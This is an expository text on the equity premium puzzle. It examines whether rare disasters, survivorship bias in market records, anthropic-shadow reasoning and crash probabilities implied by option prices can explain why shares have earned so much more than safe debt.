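The second line requires shares to be correctly priced, and the first keeps the weights as close to equal as this allows. Suppose that in 90 years out of 100 consumption grows by 2% and shares earn 10% more than safe debt, and that in the other ten consumption falls by 3% and shares earn 20% less. The average premium is 7 points. With a risk aversion of 4, shares are correctly priced only if the bad years get 29% of the total weight instead of 10%. If bad years really occurred 29% of the time, a century with ten or fewer of them would be extremely unlikely, so a shortage of bad years in the record is not a believable explanation for this premium.

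Julliard and Ghosh found much the same in real data. Even when the weights on the years could vary freely, the standard model needed very high risk aversion, both in American samples starting as early as 1890 and in eight other rich countries. But this test can only reweight years that occurred, and the United States has never had a year like Germany's 1945. They therefore added data on the sizes of disasters and the share returns recorded around the world. To explain the premium, disasters would have to strike every 6 to 10 years, rather than every 59 years as in the usual calibration.

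The equity premium puzzle seldom appeared in histories simulated from the disaster distribution that would explain the premium with low risk aversion. An economist who accepts this explanation must therefore also accept that the puzzle arose by an unlikely chance, which is a strong argument against a peso problem as its source.

Julliard and Ghosh's results depend on two choices that defenders of the theory can dispute. They use annual falls in consumption, and show that the earlier support for the theory came from treating falls over several years as if they happened in one. They also assume standard preferences, under which the value of an extra dollar depends only on how much people consume now. If people also care about bad news for the years ahead, an extra dollar can become very valuable at the start of a disaster, before most of the fall in consumption.

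### Partial recovery and a changing probability

Many countries also regain some of what they lose. Barro and Ursúa tried to separate lasting falls from temporary ones. They smoothed each country's data using only past and current values, then counted falls in the trend, which reduced the number of consumption disasters from 95 to 43.

In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2013), Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues estimated the whole course of a disaster. Barro and Ursúa are among the co-authors, and the results support much of what the critics had argued. In the average disaster, consumption falls by about 30% over about six years, then recovers roughly half of the loss. The model lets disasters strike several countries together, but it assumes that their frequency and size are the same everywhere and at all times, which Nakamura and colleagues call a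 strong assumption.

Recovery makes shares much less risky, because a share is a claim on dividends far into the future. In Barro's formula with a risk aversion of 4, a permanent fall of 15% contributes about a seventh as much to the premium as a permanent fall of 30%. Spreading the fall over several years reduces the premium further. Share prices crash when the disaster begins, years before consumption reaches its lowest point, and people who expect worse years ahead want to save, which supports share prices.

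Nakamura and colleagues match the equity premium with a risk aversion of 6.4. At that level, a model with instant and permanent disasters would give a premium ten times too large, and a model without disasters would give one a tenth of the right size. If bonds partly default in some disasters, matching the premium requires a risk aversion of 7.5.

The match also requires assuming that people are quite willing to move consumption from one year to another. If they are not, they want to save so much at the start of a disaster that share prices rise, and the model predicts a negative premium in normal times. Share prices usually crash when disasters begin, which Nakamura and colleagues take as evidence that people are quite willing to shift consumption. Other economists, using different data, have estimated that this willingness is close to zero.

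Huang, Jin and Zhou's *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters* extends this model to 42 countries, with data going back to 1833, and lets the probability of disaster change from year to year. Each country's probability can jump because of its own troubles or a world disaster. The extended model requires a risk aversion of 5.2.

| Study | How disasters unfold | Risk aversion needed |
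|---|---|---|
| Barro | At once and permanently | About 4 |
| Barro and Ursúa | At once and permanently | 3.5 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Over several years, with about half the loss recovered | 6.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Over several years, with recovery and a changing probability | 5.2 |

All of these are below Mehra and Prescott's limit of 10 but well above most of the estimates they cited. More realistic assumptions about disasters have made the explanation less impressive but have not ruled it out.

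The longer record adds fewer independent events than the number of countries suggests. Huang and colleagues find four periods in which the probability of a world disaster reached at least 25%: 1838–39, 1913–21, 1930–33 and 1939–45. Four events in about 180 years give a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 5.7% a year. The upper limit is lower than the 8.8% from three events in a century, but it is still almost ten times the lower limit.

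### Disaster risk as dark matter

A theory that relies on rare events can look impossible to refute, because a defender can always choose a probability that fits. Huang and colleagues note that economists including Chen, Dou and Kogan (2024) have compared disaster risk to dark matter because its rarity makes it so hard to measure directly. A century with one disaster is only about 2.5 times as likely if the true rate is 1% a year as if it is 3%, so such a record is weak evidence for the lower rate. Yet the premium that disasters produce is three times as large at the higher rate. The historical record will therefore seldom contradict a rate chosen to match share returns.

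The size of disasters is even harder to estimate than their frequency. Barro assumes that investors know how much growth varies in ordinary years. Martin Weitzman argued that they have to learn this, and that their uncertainty gives the distribution of growth they expect fat tails, which have much the same effects as rare disasters. If growth follows a bell curve of unknown width, an investor with fifty years of data should consider a fall of five standard deviations more than ten times as likely as a bell curve with the estimated width implies. This ratio grows without limit as the fall gets larger.

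More data shrink this effect for a fall of any given size, but never remove it from the far end of the tail. With standard preferences, the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially as log consumption falls, while the probability the investor assigns to a fall declines only as a power of its size. The expected value of a safe dollar is therefore infinite, whether the investor has fifty years of data or fifty thousand. Because no record can establish a limit on how bad things can get, an economist has to assume one to get a finite price.

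Christopher Sims raised a similar difficulty in the discussion of Barro and Ursúa's paper. He observed that their largest falls are around 70%, and that it is hard to tell whether disasters become rarer gradually or abruptly near that size, though the answer greatly affects prices. William Nordhaus added that deaths in wars seem to follow a distribution with no finite mean or variance, so the usual estimation methods may not work for consumption either.

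Some parts of the theory can still be tested, and some have failed. Julliard and Ghosh rejected the simplest version, which assumes annual falls, standard preferences and low risk aversion. They also tested whether the theory explains why some shares earn more than others, and found that it made the standard model perform worse. Nearly all shares do badly in a disaster, so giving bad years more weight makes shares look more alike in risk, when the theory needs them to differ.

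The probability of disaster can also be estimated without financial data. Huang and colleagues use only consumption, so they can fairly test their estimate against share prices. The resulting index helps predict excess returns on shares over long horizons, both over time and across countries. Had it not, that would have counted against the theory. But they still choose the level of risk aversion to fit the returns, so matching the average premium is not independent evidence for the theory.

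Waiting through years without a disaster is the slowest way to test an assumed rate of global disasters. Rejecting a rate of 3% a year at 95% confidence takes a century without one, and rejecting a rate of 1% takes three centuries.

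## Markets and observers that survived

A record may contain no disaster because the researcher happened to collect it in a quiet period, or because a disaster would have destroyed the record.

For the investor who faces one crash in a hundred months, most five-year records overstate the return, but the average over all of them is correct. If funds that hold this position close after a crash and the database drops closed funds, every remaining record shows about 1% a month, although the true average is 0.39%. These records agree with one another, so adding more of them only increases researchers' confidence in the wrong figure. Economists call this error survival bias.

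Collecting data for longer doesn't correct this bias either, because the crash removes the whole record. If the sample were only too short, waiting would eventually bring a crash into the data. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues measured the effect for American mutual funds in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002). Leaving out defunct funds raised the average return by 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and by 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Funds seem to close after several poor years rather than one, which typically makes the bias grow with the length of the sample.

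### A market that closes at a floor

Whole stock markets can close too. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) point out in *Survival* that studies of returns implicitly assume that a security lasted long enough to enter the sample. Goetzmann describes their model in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, an essay from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In it, share prices follow a random walk with a steady drift, and the market disappears if they touch a floor.

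In a simple example, a share index starts at 100 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 20 points each decade, so its expected change is zero. The market closes if the index reaches 60. Over four decades there are 16 equally likely paths, and six of them reach 60. The ten surviving markets end at an average of 124, while the average over all 16, counting the closed markets at 60, is still 100. Someone who studies only the markets that are still open will find an average gain of 6 points a decade, even though investors had no reason to expect any gain.

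The survivors also show a pattern that the random walk does not contain. Their average gain is 8 points in each of the first two decades and 4 points in each of the last two, because survival depends most on good luck while the index is still close to the floor. Brown and colleagues likewise find that a surviving market in their model has a higher average return near the beginning of the record than near the end.

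Prices also appear to recover from falls. Among the ten survivors, a rise follows a fall 80% of the time but follows another rise only 55% of the time, because an index that has dropped to 80 must go up next or leave the sample. An investor might infer from these data that shares always recover. Brown and colleagues conclude that tests on surviving markets are biased towards rejecting a random walk.

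The pattern that matters most for the equity premium is a false link between risk and reward. In this table, only the size of the moves changes:

| Size of each move | Markets that survive | Average final index of the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 94% | 103 |
| 20 points | 63% | 124 |
| 40 points | 38% | 167 |

None of these markets has an expected gain, yet the riskier ones look more rewarding. A higher floor also increases the bias, as NBER's essay explains. With moves of 20 points and a floor at 80, the surviving markets end at an average of 133.

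### The United States and 38 other markets

Most long-run estimates of the return on shares came from the United States, which had an unusually successful century. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collected share price indexes for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. From 1921 to 1996, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. At those rates, American prices multiplied by about 23 over the 75 years, while prices in the median market nearly doubled. An earlier version, summarised in NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, gave rates of 4.73% and 1.5%.

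NBER's summary calls the American figure the highest "uninterrupted" return. War, expropriation and political upheaval interrupted many of the other markets, and a researcher has to decide how to treat the gaps. Suppose an index stands at 100 when its market closes and at 20 when trading resumes ten years later. If the researcher joins the two prices, the record shows a loss of about 15% a year. If the researcher treats the periods before and after the closure as separate series, neither series includes the loss.

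For some markets, prices from before and after a closure cannot be joined into one series. The Russian market closed in the revolution of 1917, so any series that starts in 1921 omits its shareholders' losses. Chinese shareholders lost their holdings after the communist victory in 1949, and when the Shanghai exchange reopened in 1990, it listed different companies. A median return taken over markets with usable prices is therefore probably still too high.

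The American lead could reflect luck rather than a higher expected return. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, a 75-year average has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The best of 39 independent markets with identical prospects would then beat the typical one by about 5 points through luck alone, more than the actual American lead of 3.5 points. Anyone who chooses the American record because it is long and successful is selecting a market by its results, which exaggerates the expected return even if every market survived.

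The 3.5 points leave out dividends and compare shares with inflation rather than with safe debt, so they do not measure an error in the equity premium. Barro found that government bills often did as badly as shares in countries that lost a war, so the premium there may have been much less disappointing than the return on shares.

### How often markets would have to fail

Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, derive a relation between a market's chance of surviving and the average bias among survivors. They conclude that the bias can be large only if the probability of failure is unrealistically high, given the history of the world's markets.

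The formula for a missing disaster, p(N − D), makes the difficulty clear. If failure comes without warning and costs shareholders everything, N − D is about 100 percentage points, so the bias is roughly equal to the yearly probability of failure:

| Bias in the annual return | Chance that a market lasts a century |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 61% |
| 1 point | 37% |
| 3 points | 5% |
| 6 points | 0.2% |

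A bias of 3 percentage points a year would account for about half of the American equity premium. For the bias to be that large, about 3 percent of markets would have to fail each year, and only about four of 39 would have lasted from 1921 to 1996 without wiping out their shareholders. At least six did: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Sweden and Switzerland.

In Brown and colleagues' model, markets decline towards a floor instead of failing suddenly, but the bias is similar. Suppose share prices grow by an average of 3% a year in logs, with a standard deviation of 20%, and the market closes permanently if prices fall to half their starting level. The market then has about a one-in-three chance of closing within a century, and the survivors' average growth is about 0.65 percentage points above the true 3%. Even if a market closes as soon as prices are a fifth below their starting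 level, which would happen to 71% of markets, the bias is only about 1 percentage point.

Li and Xu's argument about survival is convincing, but a researcher who picks the best-performing surviving market can still overestimate the premium. Later studies addressed this by using more countries. In a 2002 book, Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton compared 16 countries over the twentieth century and found that British returns were only slightly below American ones, despite Britain's relative economic decline. In a later version of their data, covering 17 countries from 1900 to 2005, shares beat bills by 4.7% a year on a world index and by 5.5% in the United States. On this evidence, the American record overstates the premium by less than one percentage point a year.

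A world index also limits the bias from leaving out failed markets, since it weights each country by the value of its shares. If markets worth a tenth of the world total in 1900 had all gone to zero, leaving them out would raise the measured return over the next century by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Omitting failures distorts the estimated chance of a bad outcome more than the estimated average return. Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty used data from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019, including the unsuccessful periods. They estimated a 12% chance that a diversified investor would lose money after inflation over thirty years. Estimates from American data alone make such a loss look very unlikely.

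### When the disaster removes the observer

Economists know about the Russian shareholders because people elsewhere kept records, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is named for the part of history that no one could observe, and argues that this gap leads scientists to underestimate dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Ćirković had already argued in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) that people may expect a large catastrophe tomorrow but can't expect to find traces of one that would have prevented their existence today.

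Their basic model covers a single period. A supervolcano erupts with probability P, and if it does, humans survive with probability Q. For someone alive at the end, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an eruption took place:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. Ćirković and colleagues divide 1/2 by 1/11 to get an "overconfidence parameter" of 5.5, and say that the actual probability of an eruption is 5.5 times the initial estimate. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They infer that the probability of events that would certainly end humanity can't be reliably estimated from history.

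This would weaken Piet Hut and Martin Rees's 1983 argument that particle colliders were unlikely to destroy the planet. They reasoned that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reply that observers will always find their own planet intact, however often such disasters happen.

The argument applies only to estimates that rest on the Earth's own past. Astronomers can estimate the danger from a passing black hole by studying the stars near the Sun, and can partly estimate the danger from supernovae by watching other galaxies. Impacts are an intermediate case. The Moon preserves its craters better than the Earth does, but scientists cannot yet date enough lunar craters, and most of the large ones come from an exceptional period about four billion years ago.

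### Survival as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 1/11 but rejects the conclusion. Someone who knows that P is 1/2 and that nobody has died out should expect to find eruptions in about 1/11 of past periods. It does not follow that someone who finds eruptions in 1/11 of past periods should think P is 1/2.

Suppose humanity has lived through eleven periods with exactly one eruption, and Q is 1/10. The two candidates for P fare as follows:

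| | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of surviving with exactly one eruption | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Given survival, a single eruption is about four times as likely if P is 1/2 as if P is 1/11. Ćirković and colleagues noticed this effect. But survival itself is about 280 times as likely if P is 1/11, and the whole record favours 1/11 by 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin flips gives exactly the same odds between the same two probabilities. Once the number of eruptions is known, the chance that none was fatal depends only on Q, so survival gives no further information about P.

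Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, like reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is. He applies the same reasoning to eruptions that no one would survive, where Q is zero. In his view, a long history without eruptions is like a coin landing tails 1,000 times in a row, and people should conclude that P is close to zero. The rule of three would then apply as usual.

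Defenders of the shadow can object that survival should not count as evidence, because everyone who asks the question has survived. Thomas compares this with a woman whose fishing net has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, and learns nothing about smaller ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. What she should believe depends on the evidence she has, not on whether she could have had different evidence.

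His other example is closer to stock markets. Ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet have avoided fatal heart attacks for a century, but this is weak evidence for the diet if a researcher went looking for centenarians. It would be strong evidence if the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100. Similarly, a researcher who chose the American market for its long record can learn little from its survival, while someone who had picked the United States in 1900 would have real evidence.

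### Where the two sides part

Thomas argues that people may treat the Earth's survival as evidence even though they did not pick the Earth in advance. He imagines that Jill, who lives on Mars and is safe from eruptions on Earth, learns the Earth's history. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so she can surely count its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why this should bear on the rate of eruptions.

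The argument for Jill assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances once they know who they are. Thomas admits that this principle is contentious. Under a rival view, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers. A person is then ten times as likely to be any particular individual in a world of 10 people as in a world of 100, so learning who one is favours worlds with fewer people. Fatal eruptions keep populations small, which gives some support to a higher P.

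The size of this effect depends on which people the observer could have been. Suppose there are many planets like the Earth, all with the same P, and each period adds one person to every planet where life survives. The average planet has 1.2 people in total if P is 1/2, and 11.2 if P is 1/11. Someone who could have been any of these people should still favour 1/11, but by 8 to 1 instead of 72 to 1. If only people in the eleventh period count, they are all survivors, so their survival is not evidence about P, and the remaining evidence favours 1/2 by 4 to 1. The shadow therefore returns only if the possible observers are defined narrowly.

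The forum essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* also argues that the self-sampling assumption does not support the shadow, and criticises people who say that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) consider the related question of how common life is in the universe. They recommend using all the available evidence, and find that the main conclusions do not depend on which possible observers are included, as long as the group is large enough.

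The dispute affects some actual estimates less than the factor of 5.5 suggests. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that humans have existed for at least 200,000 years and conclude that the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. These bounds do not cover dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear war.

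Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then allow for the shadow by supposing that early humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If this could have happened by chance at any time, the bounds change by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate were very high, the few humans who reached that stage would have reached it early and would see a much shorter history behind them. The record becomes uninformative only if the stage requires a fixed time almost as long as the history, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. Thomas would keep the original bounds even then, because surviving that long is evidence of a low extinction rate.

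Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If planet-destroying events were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such events happen less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the inference works only if the catastrophe also prevents new planets from forming. If it destroys only existing planets, at a constant rate, a planet's formation date gives no information about that rate.

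Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space, would meet that condition. Tegmark and Bostrom's method puts the average wait for it at 2.5 billion years or more, at 95% confidence. Thomas simply counts the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as years without vacuum decay, and gets a minimum of about 4.5 billion.

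## The price of insurance against a stock market crash

The historical record contains too few disasters to establish their probability, and adding more countries and centuries has helped less than economists hoped. But every day investors trade contracts whose value depends on the chance of a future crash. A put option pays its owner if a share index is below a stated level, the strike price, when the option expires. A put with a strike far below today's index is therefore insurance against a crash, and economists have tried to infer the probability of a crash from its price.

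### From put prices to a crash probability

Suppose a share index stands at 100 and interest rates are zero. A one-year put with a strike of 70 pays 20 if the index ends at 50, and nothing if it ends above 70. If the put costs 1.20 and a crash would take the index to 50, the implied probability of a crash is 1.20/20, or 6%. If a crash would take the index only to 60, the put would pay 10, and the same price would imply 12%.

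Puts with other strikes help to determine the size of the crash. An investor who buys the put with a strike of 70 and sells one with a strike of 60 receives 10 if the index ends below 60, nothing if it ends above 70, and part of the 10 if it ends in between. This is nearly a bet that the index will end below 65. If the pair costs 0.60, the risk-neutral probability of that outcome is about 0.60/10, or 6%. The same calculation works for every pair of neighbouring strikes:

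| Put bought | Put sold | Cost of the pair | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike 60, price 0.60 | Strike 50, price 0.25 | 0.35 | 3.5% of ending below about 55 |
| Strike 70, price 1.20 | Strike 60, price 0.60 | 0.60 | 6% of ending below about 65 |
| Strike 80, price 2.30 | Strike 70, price 1.20 | 1.10 | 11% of ending below about 75 |
| Strike 90, price 4.40 | Strike 80, price 2.30 | 2.10 | 21% of ending below about 85 |

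Subtracting one row from the next gives the probability of each range. For example, the index has a 2.5% chance of ending between about 55 and 65. If the strikes are close enough together, put prices give the whole risk-neutral distribution. With zero interest, the slope of the put price at strike K is the risk-neutral probability of ending below K, and the rate at which the slope changes is the probability density. This calculation doesn't require data on past crashes or a model of the economy.

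### Why one price fits many probabilities

The difficulty is that investors pay more for insurance when they dislike the event more, as well as when they think it more likely. Let p be the physical probability of a crash, q the risk-neutral probability, and m the value of an extra dollar in a crash relative to its value in ordinary times. Then

q/(1 − q) = m × p/(1 − p).

An option price gives q, but it does not separate m from p. All four rows of this table fit a risk-neutral probability of 6%. The last column shows how far consumption would have to fall in the crash to produce that value of m, if relative risk aversion is 4:

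| Physical probability per year | Average wait | Value of a dollar in the crash | Fall in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 years | 1.0 | None |
| 3% | 33 years | 2.1 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 years | 6.3 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 12.7 | 47% |

Using puts with more strike prices doesn't solve this problem, because the value of a dollar depends on the size of the crash. Estimating m by comparing the prices of puts with their average payoffs also has a peso problem, because deep out-of-the-money puts pay nothing in a record without a crash.

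The gap between the two probabilities can be large. *Rare Disasters, Tail Aversion, and Asset Pricing Puzzles* (Meyerheim, 2025) extends the disaster model with an extra aversion to the worst outcomes. In this version, the risk-neutral probability of a major disaster is about 13% a year and the physical probability is about 1.7%, according to a research centre's summary, *The Market Prices Disasters as 1‑in‑8 (Even If History Says 1‑in‑60)*. The 13% comes from fitting the model to long-run share returns and the historical frequency of disasters, not from put prices.

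With these figures, m is about 8.6. The historical record can rule out 13% as the physical probability, because the United States would then have had only about one chance in 70,000 of going a century with no more than one disaster. The record is much less useful for explaining m. With a consumption fall of 29%, as in Meyerheim's calibration, standard preferences would give the same m if risk aversion were about 6.3. The summary estimates that it could take 40 years of annual data to distinguish the model from one with standard preferences.

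### Assumptions that separate fear from odds

Barro and Liao (2020), in *Rare Disaster Probability and Options Pricing*, separate the physical probability from the price by assuming that people have constant relative risk aversion γ and that disaster sizes follow a power law with exponent α. Leaving out small terms for growth and interest, these assumptions give

put price / index = p × T × α z^α k^(1 + α − γ) / [(α − γ)(1 + α − γ)],

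where T is the option's life in years, k is the strike divided by the index, and z is the ratio of normal output to output after the smallest disaster that counts. The formula applies to options with strikes at least 10% below the index and lives of up to six months. It implies that a put with twice the life costs about twice as much, and Barro and Liao find that it fits American option prices from 1983 to 2018.

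Comparing put prices across strikes reveals only the difference between α and γ. If that difference is 3, investors might have a risk aversion (γ) of 3.5 and face a power law with an exponent (α) of 6.5, or they might not mind risk at all and face a power law with an exponent of 3. The same put prices fit both cases, but falls of more than 40% are about 13 times as likely in the second.

Barro and Liao hold α, γ and z fixed, so they attribute changes in put prices over time to changes in p. Their estimated probability is highly correlated across countries and peaks during the financial crisis of 2008–09. American output then fell by much less than 10%, so the crisis was not a disaster by Barro and Ursúa's definition. Investors may have been right about the danger and escaped it, or overestimated it. They may also have become more averse to losses, which would appear in the estimates as a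 higher p.

The link with later growth suggests that the estimates contain some information about the actual odds. When Barro and Liao's estimated probability of disaster rises, the worst outcomes for growth become worse while the best ones hardly change. Fear alone would not have this effect unless it also damaged the economy.

In *What is the Expected Return on the Market?*, Martin (2015) derives a lower bound on the equity premium from option prices, using only weak assumptions. The bound averages about 5% and implies a premium above 20% at the height of the 2008 crisis. He needs a stronger assumption to turn the same prices into a probability that the market will fall.

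### Options before the crash of 1987

Barro and Liao credit David Bates with pioneering the use of deep puts to infer disaster probabilities. In 1991, Bates studied options on American share-index futures from 1985 to 1987 to see whether investors had expected the crash of October 1987. He found that puts with low strikes became unusually expensive in the year before the crash. Using a pricing model that allowed for sudden jumps, he also inferred that between October 1986 and August 1987 investors feared a crash.

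But he found no strong fear of a crash in the two months before it happened. Someone who relied on option prices would have seen less danger in September 1987 than six months earlier. The crash therefore supports the idea that investors had allowed for such an event, but not that they knew when it was coming.

Investors also paid for protection against many crashes that never came. *Macroeconomic Tail Risks and Asset Prices* (Schreindorfer, 2019) opens with Bates's later joke that option markets have predicted "nine out of the past five market corrections". Option prices include a risk premium, so some overprediction is to be expected.

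### Smaller disasters than the model needs

Economists can check whether a disaster model produces the right option prices even without separating p from m. They usually compare implied volatilities. An option's implied volatility is the volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula, which assumes that returns follow a bell curve, gives the option's market price.

In the example with disasters of 24% and 55%, the model makes ordinary puts far too cheap, because shares hardly move until a disaster strikes, and makes deep puts very expensive by comparison. With a disaster probability of 1.7% a year and a risk aversion of 4, a three-month put with its strike at today's index costs about 1.3% of the index, an implied volatility of about 6%. In the data of *Understanding Index Option Returns* (Broadie, Chernov and Johannes, 2009), options near the current index had an average implied volatility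 of 17%. In the model, a put with a strike 30% lower costs about 0.4% of the index, an implied volatility of about 45%.

Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011), in *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options*, found a similar mismatch in a model close to Barro's. The model's implied volatilities were lower than those in the market and fell much too steeply as the strike price rose. Option prices confirmed that extreme events matter for returns, but implied smaller and less frequent ones than the macroeconomic model requires. This is independent evidence against Barro's calibration, which did not use option prices.

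Seo and Wachter (2013), in *Option Prices in a Model with Stochastic Disaster Risk*, reply that the problem comes from assuming a constant probability of disaster. If the probability varies, as in Wachter's 2013 model, shares are volatile even in ordinary times, which raises the price of puts near the current index. Puts also gain value just as people become more anxious, so investors will pay extra for them. Seo and Wachter used that model's parameters, which Wachter had chosen without options data, and matched the average level of implied volatility and its slope across strikes.

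This result is impressive because they did not adjust the model to fit the prices it explained. But to match how implied volatilities change over time, they had to add a second source of variation in disaster risk. The model also fails a test based on two indexes of expected volatility, VIX and SVIX. Both are calculated from option prices, but VIX puts more weight on deep out-of-the-money puts, so the gap between them measures how much investors pay for protection against extreme falls. Schreindorfer's 2020 conference slides give an average gap of 0.57 in the data and 6.44 in Wachter's model, so this protection is roughly ten times as expensive in the model as in the market.

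### Which returns earn the equity premium

Beason and Schreindorfer (2022), in *Dissecting the Equity Premium*, use options to ask which share returns investors are paid to bear. The average return under the risk-neutral distribution equals the safe rate. If f(R) is the physical probability density of a monthly return R, and f*(R) is the average risk-neutral density, the equity premium is therefore

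the integral of R × [f(R) − f*(R)] over all returns.

Each range of returns contributes separately to this integral. Suppose falls averaging 20% happen in 1.1% of months, but their risk-neutral probability is 3.6%. They contribute −20% × (1.1% − 3.6%), or 0.5 percentage points a month, which is about 6 points a year.

Beason and Schreindorfer estimate the physical distribution of returns from actual returns and the risk-neutral distribution from option prices. They find that about 80% of the average premium comes from monthly returns below −10%, while returns below −30% contribute very little. Most of the premium therefore compensates investors for monthly falls of between 10% and 30%, which are severe but have occurred in the US market.

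Their 2019 draft, which Schreindorfer's slides reproduce, compares the data with several models for monthly returns between −34% and −11.3%. The last column gives the risk-neutral probability of such a month divided by the physical one:

| | Share of the equity premium | Physical probability per month | Risk-neutral ÷ physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| American data, 1990–2018 | 90% | 1.1% | 3.2 |
| Barro's 2009 model | 2% | 0.1% | 1.7 |
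| Wachter's 2013 model | 5% | 0.7% | 1.2 |
| Backus and colleagues' model | 30% | 2.1% | 1.4 |
| Schreindorfer's model | 72% | 0.8% | 4.7 |

Barro's model can produce the right total premium, but almost none of it comes from the falls that account for the premium in the data. In Wachter's model, such falls are nearly as common as in reality, but investors do not mind them enough. Beason and Schreindorfer conclude that the models they tested, including habit, long-run-risk and disaster models, put too low a price on the risk of stock market crashes.

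A disaster missing from the sample is unlikely to reverse the result for monthly falls of more than 30%. Their contribution to the premium is their size times the amount by which their risk-neutral probability exceeds their physical probability. Raising the physical probability to allow for missing disasters would reduce this contribution further. Its upper limit depends only on put prices, which are too low for these falls to account for much of the premium.

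The estimate for smaller crashes is less secure because it rests on only about four months, or 1.1% of the 29-year record. The 95% confidence interval for their frequency runs from about 0.3% to 2.9% of months. If the true rate were 2.9%, these crashes would contribute only about a quarter as much to the premium.

Even so, the result limits how much of the equity premium can be a peso problem. With a probability of 1.1% a month, such falls happen about once every seven or eight years, so a ninety-year record should contain around a dozen. Most of the premium then compensates investors for events economists have repeatedly observed, and the absence of a disaster cannot be the main reason the premium looks large.

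### What defenders of disaster models can answer

A disaster can unfold over several months, and four monthly falls of 16% are enough to halve a share index. A month in which shares lose 15% could be an ordinary correction or the start of a depression, and investors who can't tell which will value protection highly. This could explain why so much of the premium comes from months with falls of 10% to 30%. But defenders of the disaster explanation still need a model that produces this result. In Wachter's model, where fear of disaster varies, only 5% of the premium comes from such months.

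Another answer is that a deep put may not pay in a disaster. Seo and Wachter leave out the risk that an option's seller will not pay, but call it potentially important. A put on the Russian market would have been of little use in 1917. If investors expect only half of all puts to pay in the worst disasters, they will pay only half as much for that protection. Put prices would then understate how much investors fear such disasters, but this would not explain why they pay so much for protection against smaller falls.

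Schreindorfer proposes that people are especially averse to disappointment. In his model, an extra dollar becomes almost eleven times as valuable when consumption falls below a threshold related to what people expected. The shocks are no larger than those in ordinary recessions, yet the model matches the equity premium and the main features of option prices. Overall, people in the model are as risk-averse as people with standard preferences and a relative risk aversion of about ten. With the same shocks and standard preferences, the model would need a risk aversion of 34.

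The model also relies on shares doing badly when consumption does. The correlation between dividend growth and consumption growth is 0.52 over all years from 1930 to 2017, and 0.59 in the half of those years with the lowest consumption growth. Schreindorfer shows that a bivariate normal distribution would imply a lower correlation in bad years than overall, but the observed increase is small and imprecisely measured.

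### The profits from selling puts

People who sold puts on American shares made large profits for many years. Broadie and colleagues cite estimates that buyers lost an average of 40% a month on puts with strikes near the current index, and 95% a month on puts with strikes far below it. Sellers should earn some profit for taking on the risk of a crash, but their profits could also be high because the record contains fewer crashes than that risk would produce on average.

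Suppose a deep put costs 0.20 and pays 20 in a crash that happens in one month out of a hundred. The price is exactly fair, so the buyer's expected return is zero. Broadie and colleagues had samples of about 200 months. In a record of that length:

| Crashes in 200 months | Probability | Buyer's average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | −100% |
| 1 | 27% | −50% |
| 2 | 27% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 32% | +50% or better |

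A researcher therefore has a 40% chance of finding that buyers lost at least half their money on average, even though nobody overpaid.

Broadie and colleagues compared the actual returns on puts with what puts would have earned in many simulated histories of share prices. The actual average losses on deep puts were not statistically distinguishable from those in the Black–Scholes model, which contains no sudden crashes. One reason is that a fairly priced put should lose money on average, because it pays when shares fall and shares usually rise. The other is that returns on deep puts are too erratic for a short record to reveal much. The large losses of put buyers are therefore not evidence that puts were overpriced or that a peso problem was responsible.

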